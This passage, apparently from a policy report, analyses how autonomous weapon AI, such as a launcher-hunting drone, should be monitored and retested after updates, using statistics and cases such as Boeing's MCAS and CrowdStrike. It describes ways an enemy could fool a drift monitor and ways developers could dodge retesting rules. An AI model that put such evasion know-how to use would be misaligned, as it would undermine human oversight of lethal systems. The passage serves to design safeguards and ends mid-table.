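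The enemy can also cause drift deliberately. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, and Russian forces are increasingly trying to counter such drones (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield as enemy evasion methods improve. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting still captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

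Unfamiliar camouflage might trigger a drift detector, but a good decoy might not, because it looks like the launchers in the test images. The incoming data would seem normal and the model's confidence would stay high while the drone attacked a plywood decoy. The written triggers for retesting should therefore also include intelligence reports of new decoys or tactics, even if no automatic check has detected a change.

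An enemy could exploit the monitor itself. If the enemy learned that smoke causes a unit to ground its drones, it could keep them grounded cheaply by burning tyres. It could also avoid triggering the monitor by changing its camouflage a little each week. This could work if the unit keeps replacing its reference images with recent footage, because each week's images would resemble the last. Keeping the original test images as a fixed reference would make such gradual changes harder to hide.

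### Between the alarm and the retest

The American duty to monitor fielded weapons is meant to identify when they need more testing, but tests can take weeks, and a commander has to decide what to do with the drone that night. The main options have different costs:

| Action | When it fits | Cost to the commander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict where or when the drone operates | The problem is limited to a condition the unit can avoid, such as snow | The enemy can move launchers in those conditions |
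| Require a person to approve each attack | The person can see the target well enough to judge | The drone needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, and each supervisor can manage fewer drones |
| Revert to an earlier version or restart | A recent update, field learning or long running time caused the problem | The unit loses the benefits of the newer version, or the weapon for the length of the restart |
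| Suspend use | Nobody knows the cause, or the failure could endanger civilians | The unit loses the drone entirely and may use a less accurate weapon instead |

Reverting to an earlier software version is often the wrong response when the surroundings have changed, because that version may never have passed a test in the new conditions, such as snow. Requiring human approval for each attack is closer to current practice among the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Air Force Times, which all said they leave the final decision to a human operator. Approval helps less if the operator relies on the same faulty label as the drone.

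Restricting the drone is easier if officials approved it task by task. The Department of Defense describes this approach, task-based certification, as approving a system for limited operations first and for more as it matures. After an alarm about snow, the unit could give up only the approvals that involve snow and keep using the drone to hunt launchers in clear desert.

The harm done by suspending a weapon also depends on whether it attacks or defends. If a unit grounds the drone, some launchers will survive for longer. If the Army had switched off the Patriot at Dhahran for several weeks of tests, the air base would have lost that battery's protection against Scuds. Even installing new software took a Patriot out of action for one or two hours, and the Army did this six times during the conflict. Restarting the system every few hours would have been a much better interim measure, but to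 set a safe interval, officials would have had to work out how quickly the error grew.

For each trigger, the programme should write down a default action in advance, along with the evidence that would end it. For snow, the default might be to keep the drone out of snow-covered areas until it has passed recognition tests on snow images and flown a mission over snow. The restriction should stay in force even if the alarm stops, because the monitor may have missed the next day's drift.

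## Deciding how many tests a change calls for

Before a unit flies the drone over snow again, testers have to show that it recognises launchers and lorries there, and somebody has to decide how many trials are enough. The number depends mainly on the highest failure rate officials will accept and how confident they want to be that the true rate is no higher.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the drone has a probability *p* of failing in any one trial, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A drone that fails 1 percent of the time will pass 100 trials in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence of a lower failure rate. Testers who want confidence *C* need enough trials that a drone at the limit would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

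```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C
n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)
```

The inequality reverses in the second line because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For 95 percent confidence, the rule gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Programmes sometimes use fewer runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The simple rule gives 22, and 14 runs without a failure give only 77 percent confidence, so the smaller figure must depend on further assumptions.

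The rule can also fail weapons that meet the limit. A drone that fails in 0.5 percent of trials has half the failure rate that a 1 percent limit allows, but it has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers should therefore decide before they start whether to allow a failure. If they extend the test only after seeing one, they no longer have the confidence they planned for.

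The trials also have to be a random sample of the situations the drone will meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often have a different distribution from real operations. Testers can use images chosen for their difficulty to find faults, but they can't count those images toward the 299 trials.

Repeated tests may not be independent. If testers photograph 30 lorries ten times each, and the model gets all ten pictures of a lorry either right or wrong, they effectively have 30 trials instead of 300. A perfect score would then rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), independence can be a reasonable assumption when a system has to act only rarely and its software and surroundings effectively reset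 in between. This might hold for separate missions, but probably not for successive images from one flight.

### Live trials and simulation

If a range mission takes ten days, as in the earlier example, 299 missions would take more than eight years and 2,995 would take 82 years. Ten successful missions would take 100 days and rule out only failure rates above 26 percent.

Carmakers have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a developer might need about 844 million failure-free miles to show, with 95 percent confidence and a safety factor of two, that a self-driving car has half the human failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate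 through statistical testing.

Testers can make some live trials cheaper by putting the component in a different vehicle. In *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026), a US Navy team describes installing a missile's automatic flight-termination system in a crewed NASA aircraft. The pilots deliberately crossed virtual boundaries, and the system correctly issued its termination commands. The aircraft returned from the flight, which cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods. The system received the same kinds of data as it would in a missile but was mounted differently, so the flight is better evidence about the boundary logic than about how the equipment withstands a launch.

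Simulation can supply far more trials, but ordinary simulation is inefficient when failures are rare. Suppose a lorry crosses the drone's view in dust at dusk in one of every 1,000 missions, and the drone wrongly attacks it 10 percent of the time. That is one wrongful attack in 10,000 missions, so 1,000 ordinary simulated missions would probably contain none. Testers could instead simulate that scene 1,000 times, see about 100 attacks, and multiply the 10 percent by the scene's frequency to estimate the overall rate.

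This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a version that adapts its sampling toward failures. On four systems that make sequences of decisions, this version estimated failure rates more accurately than ordinary simulation and existing importance sampling.

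Running more simulated missions doesn't correct an error in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that makes the drone fail in 0.5 percent of real missions, that failure won't appear even in a million simulated runs. Testers would need 598 live missions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They can check the simulator with fewer live flights by recreating each one in simulation and comparing the simulated labels, tracks and timings with the recorded ones. Each flight provides thousands of comparisons, although it counts as only one trial under the zero-failure rule.

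Training could provide more live trials. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommends extending testing into training and operations. Flights in exercises could count towards the total if the unit recorded every outcome and the software version stayed the same.

### Comparing the old and new versions

After an update, testers often want to know whether the new version is worse than one they already trust. They can learn this with fewer images if they run both versions on the same ones. Suppose the drone's old and new models give these results:

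| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 1,834 | 66 |
| Old model wrong | 54 | 46 |

The old model is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 images, or 95 percent, and the new one on 1,888, or 94.4 percent. The 1,880 images on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 120. If the models were equally accurate, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss, and the old model would win about 60. It won 66. The test statistic is:

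```
(66 − 54)² / (66 + 54) = 1.2
```

The value does not exceed 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, so the test finds no clear difference. But this does not show that the new model is as good, because a small test could easily miss a real loss.

To rule out a serious loss, officials choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. The measured loss is 0.6 percentage points, and the standard error is about √120 / 2,000, or 0.55 points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5. The new model passes if the margin is 2 points but fails if it is 1 point, even though the difference was not significant under McNemar's test.

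The size of this test depends heavily on how often the two versions disagree. If they are equally accurate and disagree on a share *d* of images, testers need roughly 7.85 × *d* / margin² images for an 80 percent chance of passing. With a 1-point margin, this is about 4,700 images if the versions disagree on 6 percent, as here, but only 1,600 if they disagree on 2 percent. Testing each version on a separate set of images would take about 7,500 images per set, assuming both versions are 95 percent accurate. Testers can measure disagreement easily by running both versions on unlabelled footage, and then set the size of the test.

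A single margin for overall accuracy is not enough for a weapon, because an updated model could attack more lorries and still stay within the margin by finding more launchers. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats an update as acceptable only if it stays within the margin on every measure and improves at least one. The drone's owners could set separate margins for finding launchers and rejecting lorries, with a much smaller one for lorries. They might not require an improvement when an update has another purpose, such as replacing an obsolete chip.

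### When earlier results can count

Testers can keep an old result in full if tracing shows that the change could not affect it, as with the interlock tests after retraining. They can use a Bayesian calculation to give partial weight to other results, which are still relevant but less reliable.

The calculation starts with a prior, which is what the testers believe about the failure rate before seeing any results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *f* failures in *n* trials, the average estimate of the failure rate is (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 298 trials with no failures, this estimate is 1/300, and the probability that the true rate is below 1 percent is just over 95 percent.

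A simple way to discount earlier evidence is to multiply the number of old trials by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the old version passed 1,000 trials without failure. If testers give them a weight of 0.2, they count as 200, and the new version needs only 98 clean trials to reach 298. The danger is that the engineers may have overestimated how similar the versions are. If the new version actually fails in 3 percent of trials, three times the limit, its chance of passing depends on the weight like this:

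| Weight | What the 1,000 old trials count as | New clean trials required | Chance that the unsafe version passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 298 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 198 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 98 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 48 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 turns a fairly strict test into no test at all. The old results can't show what the weight should be, because they contain no information about the new version. Officials should therefore set the weight before the new trials begin, and require a minimum number of trials however similar the versions seem.

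*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) starts from an assessor's beliefs instead of choosing a weight directly. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The paper assumes that the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 percent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one of every 10,000 scenarios. It then calculates the lowest confidence the assessor could have, consistent with those beliefs, that the car will fail in at most one of every 1,000 summer scenarios.

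With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The most that winter evidence can add depends on the assessor's beliefs, so no amount of it can make up for doubts about whether the two seasons are comparable.

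The method also requires a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. A programme might have grounds to believe this when the drone moves from forest to open desert, but probably not when it moves the other way. The calculation covers changed conditions with the same software, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues take a similar conservative approach to replacement software. They note that engineers have long used the failure records of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but that software makes this harder.

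Old records may also lack the detail that testers need. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could mean that the drone missed four launchers or that it attacked four civilian lorries. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records which omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A programme that hopes to reuse its results should record the type of each error, the conditions and the software version from the first trial onward.

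### Small losses that add up

The FDA expects companies to compare each update with the original device as well as the previous version. Comparing with the original also makes small losses easier to detect once they add up. Suppose each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a point. Testers would need about 19,000 images for an 80 percent chance of detecting one such loss between two models that disagree on 6 percent of images. After ten updates, the total loss is five points, and about 380 images would give the same chance of detecting it, even if the tenth update and the original disagree on 12 percent of images.

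Feng and colleagues simulated this kind of gradual decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. In one simulation, a company repeatedly proposed medical software that was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. The margin was 5 points. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, fell from 78.8 to 71.5 percent when the approval rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved version. It ended at 77.9 percent when the rule compared proposals only with the original.

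However, comparing new versions only with the original is not enough once the software has improved. In a second simulation, the proposals got better for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Sensitivity ended at 80.1 percent when the company compared each proposal with the latest version, but at 74.9 percent when it compared them only with the original, because it could then replace a good version with a much worse one that still beat the original.

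Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far and limiting the total chance of a wrong approval over a series of updates. This method prevented the decline in the first simulation and ended at 79.9 percent in the second. It approved good updates more slowly when every proposal was a large improvement. It also performed poorly when the ranking of versions kept changing, as might happen when an enemy changes camouflage.

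Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that an automatic rule cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and rely on the automatic rule in between, which is similar to combining partial retests with periodic retests of the whole system.

### Repeated attempts on one test set

A hidden test set becomes less reliable each time developers use it. Suppose they submit 20 unfit models, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Models tested on the same images tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure. But developers who learn which models passed can adjust the next one to suit the test, which raises it. They may also select a lucky model without meaning to cheat, for example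 by training several copies with different random seeds and keeping the one that passes.

Testers can correct for this by making each test stricter. Limiting each of the 20 models to at most a 0.25 percent chance of a lucky pass keeps the total chance at or below 5 percent. For a failure rate of 1 percent, the zero-failure rule then requires ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99), rounded up to 597 trials per model, instead of 299.

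This is enough only if the developers don't learn the results between attempts. If they hear "pass" or "fail" each time, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, and they could submit a different model after each. Allowing for all of them raises the requirement to 1,678 trials:

| How developers use the test set | Clean trials required |
| --- | --- |
| One model | 299 |
| 20 models, with results hidden until the end | 597 |
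| 20 models, with each result revealed, and a new test set after the first pass | 597 |
| 20 models, with each result revealed, and the same test set throughout | 1,678 |
| 20 models, with a fresh test set for each | 11,940 in total |

The third row calls for fewer tests than the fourth because every result before a new attempt must have been "fail", so the developers have nothing to adapt to. None of these numbers applies if the developers can see which images their model got wrong, because they could then train the model on those images and pass without improving it in general.

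*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that applies this reasoning. It calculates how many labelled examples a test needs and gives a warning when developers have used up a test set. The testers then supply a new test set and can release the old one to developers for building future models.

The program's basic method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. To measure a model's accuracy within ε, with a chance of error δ, testers need ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) labels. For one percentage point and a 0.01 percent chance of error, this is about 46,000. For 32 models, δ is divided by 32 if the results stay hidden, and by 2³² if developers see each one:

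| What testers measure to within one point | Results hidden | Results revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each of 32 models | 63,000 | 157,000 |
| Difference between new and old models, basic method | 267,000 | 642,000 |
| The same difference, if under 10% of predictions change | 29,000 | 67,000 |

The number in the last row is much smaller because paired comparisons need fewer images when the models mostly agree. Testers also need to label only the images on which the two models differ, so a single update requires about 2,200 labels, which take about three hours at five seconds each.

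Renggli and colleagues tried the program on eight successive models from a competition to identify emotions in text, with 5,509 test examples. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labels for an error tolerance of two points. The improved method worked with the available examples and selected the seventh model, which did better than the eighth on the hidden test even though the eighth did better on the developers' own data.

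Fresh test sets are harder to obtain for a weapon. People can label thousands of sentences in an afternoon, but a weapons programme may have only a few dozen images of a new type of launcher. It could ration them by allowing developers a fixed number of attempts each month and keeping some images for a final test. The program also relies on conditions staying the same, so testers need new images after a real change in conditions, even if they have attempts left.

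### Matching the test to the possible harm

Officials still have to choose the failure rate to rule out. They can start from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which ranks each possible accident by its severity and probability. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 27, 2023 edition as current. This edition added a definition of civilian harm and listed civilian protection requirements as an example of what programmes must identify (Hales, 2023). By October 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and a further revision was possible (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). An Air Force supplement from May 2026 still cites revision E (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

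The standard has four severity categories. An accident that could kill someone is catastrophic, and the others are critical, marginal and negligible. An appendix, which is guidance rather than a requirement, gives numerical limits for the probability levels. Combining those limits with the standard's risk matrix and the zero-failure rule shows how many clean trials it would take to claim a medium risk with 95 percent confidence:

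| Severity | Probability level for medium risk | Highest probability | Clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Improbable | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |
| Critical | Remote | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Marginal | Occasional | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Negligible | Any | No limit | None |

Even after 2,995 trials without a failure, officials could rate the risk of an accident that might kill a civilian no lower than "serious." They would have to accept that risk formally or find other evidence that it is lower.

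The number of tests also depends on the unit of exposure. The standard allows programmes to express probability per missile firing, flight hour or other measure. Suppose officials want to limit wrongful attacks to one in 1,000 missions, and the drone sees 40 lorries per mission. The limit per lorry is then about one in 40,000, and testers who count lorries instead of missions would need about 120,000 trials without a wrongful attack. If they mistakenly applied the one-in-1,000 limit to each lorry, they would run only 2,995 trials and could approve a drone that wrongly attacked a lorry in about 4 percent of missions.

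Independent safeguards can make it easier to show that a wrongful attack is very unlikely. If a wrongful attack requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails in at most one of 1,000 cases, the combined rate is at most one in a million. Testers could run 2,995 trials of each safeguard, about 6,000 in all, and if neither fails, have at least 90 percent confidence that both meet their limits. But a supervisor who relies on the detection model's label is not an independent safeguard, so testers would need to measure how often the supervisor approves an attack after the model has made an error, rather than the supervisor's overall error rate.

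The standard also ranks software by the severity of the harm it could contribute to and the degree of control it has. The drone's engagement logic would probably be in the top class, which calls for the most analysis and testing, while a fuel display would rank much lower. The standard's guidance lists both limited and 100 percent regression testing as options but does not assign either to a class. A programme could decide in advance to require all regression tests after any change that affects top-class software, and a limited set after other changes.

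## Who applies the triggers, and how triggers fail

A programme can decide in advance to rerun every regression test after a change to its most dangerous software, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular update is such a change. For the launcher-hunting drone, four parties could do it:

| | What they know best | What may bias them | Time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Exactly what changed in the code and data | The company earns money by delivering updates | Minutes |
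| Programme office | The whole weapon, its approvals and its budget | The office answers for delays and overspending | Days |
| Independent tester | How earlier versions failed, and what the old tests covered | Testers take the blame for missed faults but seldom for delays | Days or weeks |
| Field commander | The terrain, the enemy and how the unit really uses the drone | The unit may need the update tonight | Minutes or hours |

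As in the civilian regimes, the developer has to classify each change first. An independent tester has the best incentives but can't examine everything. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversaw 173 systems at the end of September 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). If each had one update a month, the office would have to classify more than 2,000 changes a year. A "militarily significant change" is also one of the reasons a weapon can be put under the office's oversight, so someone else may have to notice the change first.

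A workable compromise is for the developer to propose a class for each change and the programme office to sign it. The tester could overrule them and would recheck a random sample. A commander could demand more testing than the class requires, or stop using the drone, but could not reduce the testing. Commanders could still adjust settings within a range testers had already covered.

Some suppliers can change a model remotely. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, tells agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define "materially", so a supplier that considered its retrained model a routine improvement might not tell the government. Contracts could prevent this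 by requiring suppliers to notify the government of every change and get approval for material ones.

The Pentagon is also concentrating authority over drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says the new command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that its planners intend to discuss acquisition authorities for it with Congress. One organisation could then both buy the drones and direct their use. That might speed up classification, but it would make an outside tester more important.

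### Calling a change minor

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a retest is to describe a change as too small to need one, and the developer may believe it. An auditor should be suspicious if the share of "minor" updates rises before deadlines, or if the justifications describe the size of the edit and not its effects. A more direct check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored images. An update that changes the drone's output on 4 percent of them was wrongly classified as minor.

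The auditor can check a random sample of updates instead of every one. If a tenth of the updates a programme classified as minor were misclassified, a random sample of 29 of those updates would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one misclassified update.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a change to one function can matter. The function, MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the aircraft's angle to the airflow and the g-force were both high, and it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees there, and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger the function repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight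 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the 2016 change to MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training said they had not known. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, had found in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

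Boeing had reasons to make MCAS seem unimportant. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work. Boeing had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Some of the people checking the design for the FAA were Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

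The trigger itself may also have been faulty. The New York Times reported in 2019 that, according to the FAA, the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise. That test was based on where a failure would be most dangerous, but the change had given the function more power outside that phase. A better trigger for a weapon would reopen the safety assessment whenever a function becomes able to do more without a person, even in conditions that seem mild.

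An auditor could have noticed the problem by comparing the 0.6 degrees in the original analysis with the 2.5 degrees in the new software. For the drone, the auditor would compare every limit quoted in the safety case with the value in the installed version.

### Splitting one change into several

Suppose the drone's criteria require a range test whenever its training data grows by more than 3 percent. The engineers have 8 percent more data to add. If they add it in three releases of about 2.6 percent each, no single release triggers the test.

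Splitting an update to stay under a retesting limit is hard to distinguish from good practice, because small releases make it easier to find which change caused a fault. The auditor can look for updates that share a work order, or that engineers finished on the same day but released separately. Another sign is a cluster of updates just below the limit. If the limit is 3 percent, and 18 updates fall between 2 and 3 percent but only two between 3 and 4 percent, the limit is probably influencing how engineers divide their work into updates. Small updates may simply be more common, though, so the auditor should compare the pattern with that of a similar programme that has a different limit.

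If the rule measures each release against the last version that passed the range test, engineers would gain no exemption by splitting a change into small releases. The second release would bring the total change to about 5 percent and trigger the test.

A programme can also split the paperwork for a single change. If one office receives the new engagement logic, another the revised display and a third the training plan, each may reasonably approve its part without anyone assessing how the drone now attacks. Using the same change number on all the documents would at least let an auditor identify them as parts of one change.

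### Treating data and settings as outside the rules

Many organisations control code strictly but let data files and settings change freely. On July 19, 2024, this practice contributed to a failure that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

The computers ran Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike released new Falcon code in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent customers data files that specified which suspicious behaviour Falcon should look for. It released these files without staging, so that Falcon could respond quickly to new attacks.

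According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, the company had released code in February for a new kind of detection rule. The rule's definition listed 21 input values, but the code supplied only 20. Data files released in March and April accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. One of the rules released on July 19 required a particular 21st value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was written as if the code supplied all 21 values.

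CrowdStrike's preliminary review adds that the company had relied on its March tests of the new rule type, on the checker and on the earlier successful releases. This was a form of modular retesting, and it failed because the old tests had never used the part of the program that the new file would use. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on start-up and technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these data files and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

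Changes to the drone's boundary file, confidence thresholds and list of known decoys can also alter which vehicles it attacks, without any edit to its code. An auditor can list every file on a drone that affects its behaviour and check whether each has an entry in the change records. A missing entry is a sign that data changes are being overlooked, and so is an incident report that lists "no software change" when somebody had loaded new data the day before.

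DOT&E regularly finds differences between the tested system and the one in service. In fiscal year 2025, it judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for the ratings below adequate included fielded systems that differed from the tested ones and early fielding without operational tests. It does not specifically attribute these differences to data or settings, but a complete baseline record would reveal them whatever their cause.

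### Routine waivers

Any retesting rule probably needs an emergency waiver, like the one Directive 3000.09 allows for senior reviews. The risk is that a programme starts to plan on getting one.

An auditor should check how many releases needed a waiver, how often officials renewed one, and whether anybody ran the postponed tests. A programme that received 12 waivers in a year, each for 30 days, and completed only two of the postponed tests would have effectively dropped the retesting rule. Nearly identical justifications would also suggest this, as would an approving official who is also responsible for the delivery date.

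Conditional approvals need the same scrutiny as waivers. DOT&E commonly approves test plans with conditions, including some about insufficient resources or missing test environments, such as Arctic weather. If nobody later checks whether the programme met the conditions, the approval works much like a waiver.

The Pentagon has also made waivers easier to obtain. A January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The memorandum creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive its retesting rule. The board could not waive the legal requirement that the operational test office approve operational test plans for major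 programmes, but a cheap drone may not be part of a major programme.

### The pressure for speed

Developers can now update military AI much faster than testers can run a campaign of range tests. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, says its work with the Navy cut the time to update the recognition models in mine-hunting underwater drones from about six months to a few days. In Ukraine, recognition models need continuous updates as the enemy changes its camouflage.

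*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) argues that the Pentagon can field software faster than it can assess it. Schmidt and Guertin, both former directors of the operational test office, wrote the paper with John Robert of Carnegie Mellon University. They accept that speed is valuable and cite Aegis, a warship combat system that the Navy updated at sea in 2024. But they worry that each update requires a check that nothing else broke, and that each weapon increasingly depends on software in many others. In an experiment under the Navy's Project Overmatch, engineers sent out a new capability quickly over the air, but testing whether it worked with other systems at scale was complex and slow.

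They also describe the incentive behind many of the failures above. Programme offices and contractors sometimes reduce the risk to their budget or schedule by accepting a higher risk that the system will fail in use. Large joint exercises could reveal such failures, but they are expensive and often cut to save money.

GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) found that much of the Pentagon's testing policy did not support fast, repeated testing. GAO looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the weapon, and getting regular feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the "middle tier" of faster programmes, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations,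 partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The audit also complicates the claim that testing slows weapons down, because GAO argues that tests tend to reveal problems that began earlier, with unrealistic plans and optimistic assumptions about how the weapon would perform. Skipping the tests would leave those problems in the weapon. Programmes often blame slow delivery on problems discovered in testing. In June 2025, GAO had found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability.

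While GAO was working on the audit, the Pentagon began to reduce oversight. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, put the cut at 80 percent of the office's resources. As former directors, they might be expected to defend the office, but they raise a strong practical objection: the automated tools that might replace experienced testers are not ready. A November 2025 order also called for less test oversight and fewer testing requirements. GAO did not assess that order's effects because it had already finished its draft.

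The annual figures do not yet show harm from the cuts. The share of adequate tests in fiscal 2025 was similar to that of the previous nine years, but the fiscal year ended only four months after the May order, and much of the planning came before it. The office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four fully effective, which is a reason to keep independent tests.

The orders to move faster continued in the January 2026 memorandum, which states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and makes speed of deployment a measure of success for its main projects. The 30-day target is aimed at general-purpose models, not a drone's detection model. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI in operations does not yet cover generative AI, so the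 models with the shortest deadline are among those with the least developed test procedures.

The White House memorandum of June 5 also orders faster adoption, but it calls for rigorous testing and gave officials until October 3 to submit standard TEVV methods for review. Those methods are supposed to cover maintaining high-security AI systems after deployment, so they could help with retesting.

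Counter-drone weapons are subject to stricter rules. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a September 28 memorandum requires reviewers to treat delays as operational risks. A revised version dated November 5 requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Recording the consequences of a delay is reasonable. But if reviewers have to explain every refusal and never a hasty approval, approving becomes the safer choice for them. Officials could correct this by also recording which tests they skipped and what harm might follow.

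### When slow retesting costs lives

The case for speed is serious because a delayed update can also kill people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after the missile struck. If a unit lacks an update for recognising the enemy's new camouflage, its weapons can miss launchers, which can then keep firing.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each day without an update costs an average of 0.1 lives, and the update has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that would kill 40 people. Officials could release it immediately, run two days of automated tests that catch three quarters of such faults, or run a ten-week campaign that catches them all:

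| Policy | Expected deaths from delay | Expected deaths from a fault | Total |
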